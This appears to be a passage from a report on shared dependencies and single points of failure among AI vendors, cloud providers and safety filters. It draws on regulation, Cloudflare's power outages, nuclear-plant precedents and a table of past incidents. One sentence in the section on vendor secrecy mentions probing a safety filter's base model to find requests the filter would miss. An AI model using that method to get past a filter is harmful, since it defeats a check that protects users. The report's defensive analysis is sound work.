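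The grading scheme still requires disclosure, because the auditor has to know which model each system uses. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat unknown components as not independent, which gives a vendor that wants a good grade a reason to identify its model. However, they still have to assume that the vendor answers truthfully.

### What financial firms and their suppliers must record

Financial regulators can require information that an ordinary customer would have to negotiate for. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also record the subcontractors that underpin it.

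DORA requires contracts to state the countries or regions where the supplier provides the service and processes data. The supplier must give notice before changing these locations. A "region" need not be a cloud region, so a contract that specifies Ireland may not show whether two services use the same group of data centres. DORA has no general requirement to identify the building or the base model.

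A bank using the two filters from the worked deployment might find the same cloud company listed as a subcontractor for both. That would be a good reason to ask whether both filters depend on the same region.

EU supervisors combine the firms' registers to find suppliers that matter to the whole financial system. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the list contains 19 suppliers, which the supervisors chose partly for how much damage a large failure would do and how heavily financial firms rely on them. The supervisors can examine these suppliers' risk management and resilience directly.

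This is similar to Ford's proposal that providers unwilling to publish their dependencies might show them to a trusted third party. But the supervisors are looking for suppliers that many financial firms share, so a supplier could be too small to make their list and still be a single point of failure for both of one bank's AI vendors.

National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists IBM, Bloomberg and Orange among the other designated companies, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. None of the companies they name is primarily an AI model developer. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds, so the supervisors have some authority over models bought that way. A bank that buys a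 model directly from its developer has to record the contract whether or not the developer is on the list.

In the UK, financial firms must identify the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each of their important services. Under separate rules in force since January 2025, suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical third parties must map the facilities, technology and supply chains behind the services that matter most to the financial system. These maps could provide much more detail than the country named in a DORA contract, though regulators may see details that the suppliers' customers do not.

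The UK supplier rules apply only to companies the Treasury has designated, and it designated none in the regime's first year. The rules therefore covered no AI model provider that year, however many banks used its models.

### Vendors' case for secrecy

Vendors have legitimate reasons not to publish all their dependencies. Ford notes that how a cloud company allocates its equipment can be part of its competitive advantage. Publishing a list of suppliers could also reveal a vendor's costs or breach a confidentiality clause. If a company mainly repackages someone else's model, naming that model might encourage customers to buy it directly.

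Vendors can also argue for withholding dependency information on security grounds, because a complete map of their single points of failure would help an attacker. For example, someone who knew a safety filter's base model could test requests on that model to look for ones the filter might also miss. This argument is stronger for exact sites, security equipment and model versions than for cloud regions, which cloud companies already advertise to customers.

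Vendors also need freedom to move work during an outage, because having to notify every customer before each move could prolong it. A contract can require notice before planned changes but only after emergency moves.

Zhai argues that providers would gain from joining private comparisons, because they could learn how much they overlap with others and improve their reputation for reliability. Those incentives seem weakest for a provider that expects a poor score. Customers could change that by treating refusal to join as a reason to choose another vendor, but only if they have a suitable alternative.

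A customer often doesn't need a complete map of a vendor's dependencies. It could ask whether losing a particular region would stop the service, or whether two filters use the same base model, and accept a yes or no answer under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor may still want to limit the number of questions. Jiang, Du and Yan warn in *AnonPSI* that repeated private comparisons can reveal whether an item is on a list, even when each comparison returns only the number of matches. For example, a competitor could add one suspected supplier to its own list, repeat the comparison and see whether the number increased.

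## What the review finds and what it misses

Reviewers can only remove elements that somebody has listed. What a configuration-level single-failure review can find therefore depends on where information about a dependency exists:

| Where the dependency appears | Examples | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| In the customer's own configuration | Two gateways that use one identity service; a filter that calls the main model | The customer's own review |
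| Only in a vendor's records | Two vendors that rent from one cloud region; batteries and generators that need one controller | Disclosure or testing by the vendor |
| On no configuration list | Errors that two models share; a software defect nobody has noticed; traffic that moves between providers | Measurement, load tests and the study of past failures |

A longer list doesn't help with the dependencies in the last row. *VStress* (2026) illustrates this for model errors, using generated data. Each case was decided by a majority vote of five verdicts, and each verdict had a 35% error rate in every condition. When the errors were independent, voting raised accuracy from 66% to 77%. When the errors came partly from a shared prompt, voting raised accuracy to only 71%, and when an adversary aligned them, voting did slightly worse than a single verdict. A configuration list would look the same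 in all three cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of real models in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

Latent defects cause a different problem. A reviewer could list "the software version on every server" as an element and remove it, but the whole service would then fail. Any service that runs one version would fail this way, so the reviewer can't tell from the result whether the version has a defect.

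Load on a fallback provider is hard to list because it depends on other companies. A customer can test whether the fallback handles all of the customer's traffic. But in a real outage, the main provider's other customers may switch to the same fallback within minutes, and no customer knows how many would.

### An outage that involved all three

A failure at Cloudflare in November 2023 involved dependencies from every row of the table. Prince (2023), in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, explains that the systems customers use to change their settings ran mainly in three data centres near Hillsboro, Oregon. If one failed, the other two were supposed to carry on. When the largest lost power on 2 November, some supposedly redundant services stopped because they depended on two log-processing and analytics services that ran only in that building.

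Cloudflare could have found this in its own configuration. It had tested losing each of the other two sites, and both together. It had also switched off the redundant equipment in the largest site, but had never shut down the whole building, which contained the services that engineers had overlooked.

Other facts were known only to Flexential, which runs the building. After one outside power feed failed that morning, Flexential started its generators without telling Cloudflare. Almost three hours later, a fault on a transformer led protective equipment to shut down all ten generators. Employees said the door-access system had no battery backup, which slowed the manual restart of the generators. Flexential had not confirmed much of this account, and Prince calls part of it "informed speculation".

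Some of the problems would not have appeared on either company's list. Batteries that should have lasted about ten minutes began to fail after four minutes. When Cloudflare moved services to its backup sites in Europe, the requests that had been failing all arrived at once and overwhelmed the services.

### Why the NRC preferred narrower searches

Utilities and national laboratories had tried searching nuclear plants for hidden dependencies before the A-17 programme ended. One demonstration for the NRC analysed a large fraction of the systems at a single plant. The NRC concluded in the letter that closed the programme that a full search took considerable time and money. Even after such a search, nobody could be confident of having found all, or even most, of the adverse interactions.

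The NRC still expected focused searches to improve safety. Each interaction depended on the details of one plant, but many had features in common, such as water reaching electrical equipment or a failure of instrument power, so engineers could look for the kinds of problems that had already occurred at other plants. The NRC also expected interactions to keep happening, because they came from design errors and overlooked dependencies. Studying operating events would reveal new ones after any search had ended.

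The NRC offered this as a judgement, not a measured result. *Minutes of CRGR Meeting Number 163* (Jordan, 1989) records that a review committee changed "may" to "should" in the draft's finding on focused searches, so the published letter says they "should improve safety". An earlier draft would have asked operators to certify that they had analysed their plants for flooding. The final version dropped that request and relied on plant examinations the NRC had already requested.

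Learning from events also requires reports of them. Nuclear operators had to telephone the NRC quickly about serious events and file written accounts, which its staff reviewed daily. Customers of AI vendors mostly have status pages and whatever post-mortems the vendors choose to publish. These customers can still focus their searches on dependencies that have caused trouble before, such as credentials, shared settings files and cloud regions.

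### Partial failures

A review that considers only total failures can miss the effects of partial ones, such as the low voltage at the Millstone 2 reactor in 1976. According to Murphy and colleagues, the low voltage prevented a transfer to emergency power because the outside supply had not failed completely. A reviewer who assumed a total loss of that supply would have expected the emergency generators to take over.

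The NRC found that engineers had reasoned similarly about the systems that shut reactors down. They had assumed that a failed electricity supply would drop to zero, which was safe, so for a time they did not analyse low or high voltage. They made the same assumption about compressed air, but a partial loss of air could leave water in a space that had to be empty for the control rods to move in properly.

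A later NRC programme took up complaints from the agency's advisory committee that earlier work had covered sudden, complete losses of power and air but not gradual ones. One NRC office had recommended that every plant slowly lower its air pressure as a test. The agency did not require this because it expected other measures to be enough, and it later noted that the tests could be disproportionately expensive and might create new risks. The other measures led operators to find and fix dozens of air-system problems.

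The NRC argued that a partial loss of ventilation would be less severe than a total loss, which earlier work had already covered. That argument fails where a total loss triggers a backup and a partial loss does not, as at Millstone.

The same can happen with a gateway. Suppose it switches to the fallback after ten failed requests in a row. If the main provider stops completely, the switch takes ten requests. If 30% of requests fail at random, it takes about 240,000 requests on average, of which about 73,000 fail. At 1,000 requests an hour, that would be about ten days. A rule based on the share of failed requests would switch much sooner.

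Fault-injection exercises, in which engineers deliberately cause failures, can test for some partial failures. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of 96 academic and industry sources, describes the practice as a test of how live systems behave in turbulent conditions. Engineers can slow a service down or make some of its requests fail. But *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (2024) notes that the method relies on simple faults, which engineers can inject without knowing what a service does. Engineers can delay a safety filter this way, but to imitate one that approves the wrong answers, they need a set of harmful answers. The paper also cites an experiment on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers, in which health checks missed several kinds of failure.

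### Maintenance and temporary configurations

In May 1983, the Fort St. Vrain reactor in Colorado was not running, and one of its two diesel generators was out of service for maintenance. Murphy and colleagues report that wind and snow disturbed the outside power supply. As a precaution, staff started the other generator and connected it alongside the outside supply. An overload then cut off both, leaving the plant with only battery power.

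In 1980, two essential circuits at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio were sharing one power supply during maintenance. When both lost power, the control system reacted as if there had been an accident and moved valves, which let emergency cooling water drain into a sump. The NRC observed that several significant electrical events happened while a plant's power system was temporarily in an abnormal arrangement.

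Checking the 55 pairs of elements in the worked deployment covers every case in which one element is under maintenance and another fails, but it misses connections that staff add temporarily for the work. In both reactors, such a connection let one fault reach two supplies. In November 2026, an automatic switch similarly left Microsoft Teams sharing a gateway with Exchange Online for about 15 hours. Reviewers therefore need to list the temporary configuration and review it separately before planned work. They can do the same in advance for configurations that automatic switches would create.

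An exercise can simulate maintenance by removing two elements at once, as Cloudflare did with two of its Oregon sites. But it tests a temporary configuration only if engineers run it while that configuration is in place. The system may have the least capacity to spare at that time, so a review on paper is usually safer.

### Changes after the review

The next system upgrade can make a review out of date. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (Demirbas, Charapko and Ailijiang, 2018) reproduces the results of an older survey of 597 cloud failure reports. Among the known causes, upgrades were the most common at 16%, compared with 8% for dependencies on other services and 6% for power cuts. These shares are uncertain because 355 failures had no known cause.

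A correct finding can also become outdated when a vendor changes suppliers, as Cloudflare did when it dropped one of its two outside storage providers. Some companies update their dependency records continuously. *AID* (2021) describes a system at Huawei Cloud that uses records of requests between services to estimate how strongly each service depends on others. If a critical service depends heavily on another, engineers check whether it needs to. By the time of the paper, they had reduced more than ten unnecessary dependencies, but that count doesn't show whether outages became rarer. A system that relies on request records would also miss dependencies that don't involve requests, such as a shared power supply.

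Repeating an exercise can catch later changes too, but only in the parts that engineers test again. A customer could rerun its most important tests whenever it changes a credential, region, model or vendor, and also on a fixed schedule to catch changes that vendors don't announce.

### The same building loses power again

A test Cloudflare ran after its 2023 outage gave unusually clear results. In February 2024, its engineers cut off the largest Oregon site and found a flaw in the Oregon system that sends logs to customers. A backup in Amsterdam took over, so customers noticed nothing, and the engineers then fixed the flaw.

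On 26 March 2024, the building lost power again. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024), in *Major data center power failure (again)*, compare the two outages:

| | November 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' control panel and API | Down for at least six hours | Normal within seven minutes |
| Log delivery from Oregon | Stopped | Worked |
| Restarting the building's equipment | About 72 hours | About 10 hours |

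Analytics still failed in March, as Cloudflare expected, because it had not finished building capacity elsewhere.

This time four switchboards failed, cutting off both the main and backup power. Flexential reportedly found that someone had set the switchboards' circuit breakers to trip too easily. Cloudflare did not need to know about those settings, because its exercise had removed the whole building and so covered any cause of a complete power loss. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) describes similar exercises at Netflix that simulated the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region. Such exercises can partly make up for missing vendor information if the customer knows what runs at the site it removes.

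The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the exercise, because Cloudflare also added capacity and moved its configuration databases to a redundant design, work that had taken more than a year. The account also comes from Cloudflare itself, although customers would probably have noticed if the control panel had stayed down for hours.

### The earlier incidents in retrospect

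Another way to test the review is to ask whether information available the day before a past incident would have exposed the dependency. A "yes" below means it would have, even if nobody could have predicted the failure.

| Incident | Exposed by information from the day before? |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare's Oregon site, November 2023 | Yes, to Cloudflare, in its records of where each service ran |
| Cloudflare's storage service, June 2025 | Yes, to Cloudflare, whose engineers knew it relied on one outside cloud |
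| Cloudflare's bot-detection file, November 2025 | Yes, to Cloudflare, which sent the same file to its whole network |
| Tampering with LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes, to customers whose gateway held all their providers' credentials |
| AWS regions in the Gulf, March 2026 | Uncertain: the locations were known, but a list of components would not have linked them |
| Two Azure zones, May 2026 | Uncertain: Microsoft has not confirmed what they shared |
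| Copilot using Claude Opus, June 2026 | Yes, to customers, in Copilot's model setting |
| Irregular's security tests, 2026 | Yes, to Irregular, which worked with all four AI companies |
| Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026 | Uncertain: both used sites in Memphis, but neither company has confirmed a shared cause |
| ChatGPT, 3 September 2026 | No: nobody has identified an element it shared with the other two |
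| Google Cloud in London, October 2026 | Uncertain: Google could probably have found it by cutting the grid supply in a test |
| ChatGPT and Claude email connectors, November 2026 | Yes, to customers, since both searched the same Microsoft account |
| Exchange Online servers, November 2026 | No: Microsoft's tests had missed the defect they shared |

Customers working alone would have found three of the 13 dependencies. Information held by a vendor or contractor would have exposed another four, and four are uncertain. Disclosure would therefore have helped with more of these incidents than better customer reviews would have.

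Hindsight makes the review look better than it is. Anyone who knows which element failed can find it quickly, but before the failure it would have been one of hundreds or thousands of elements. The table also leaves out shared elements that never failed, so it can't show how many warnings a reviewer would have raised for each useful one.

The choice of incidents biases the results in both directions. Most were included because they involved a shared dependency and had a published explanation, which favours the review. But a dependency that a company found and removed in time would not have caused an incident, so the table omits the review's successes.

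In 2026 Cloudflare said that its latest resilience work, including safer configuration changes, would have prevented its global outages of 18 November and 5 December 2025. This is plausible because the engineers knew how both outages had happened, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that the work will prevent the next one.

In a fairer test, reviewers would write down and date their findings, then compare them with the outages of the following year. They would also need to record the dependencies they judged harmless, so that others could count both misses and false alarms.

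### Evidence that reviews reduce outages

Stronger evidence would come from a controlled study of similar services, only some of which had been reviewed. No such study has turned up, although a cloud company could have run one without publishing it. Cloudflare's two power failures allow a before-and-after comparison of one company at one site.

Serious outages are rare enough to make a controlled study difficult. Suppose a service has one outage from a shared dependency every five years, and a review halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 235 reviewed services and 235 unreviewed ones for a year.

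A large cloud company might have enough services and could randomly choose which teams do the review first. But the calculation assumes that services fail independently, and services at one company often fail together, so the study would need more services or more time, and preferably several companies.
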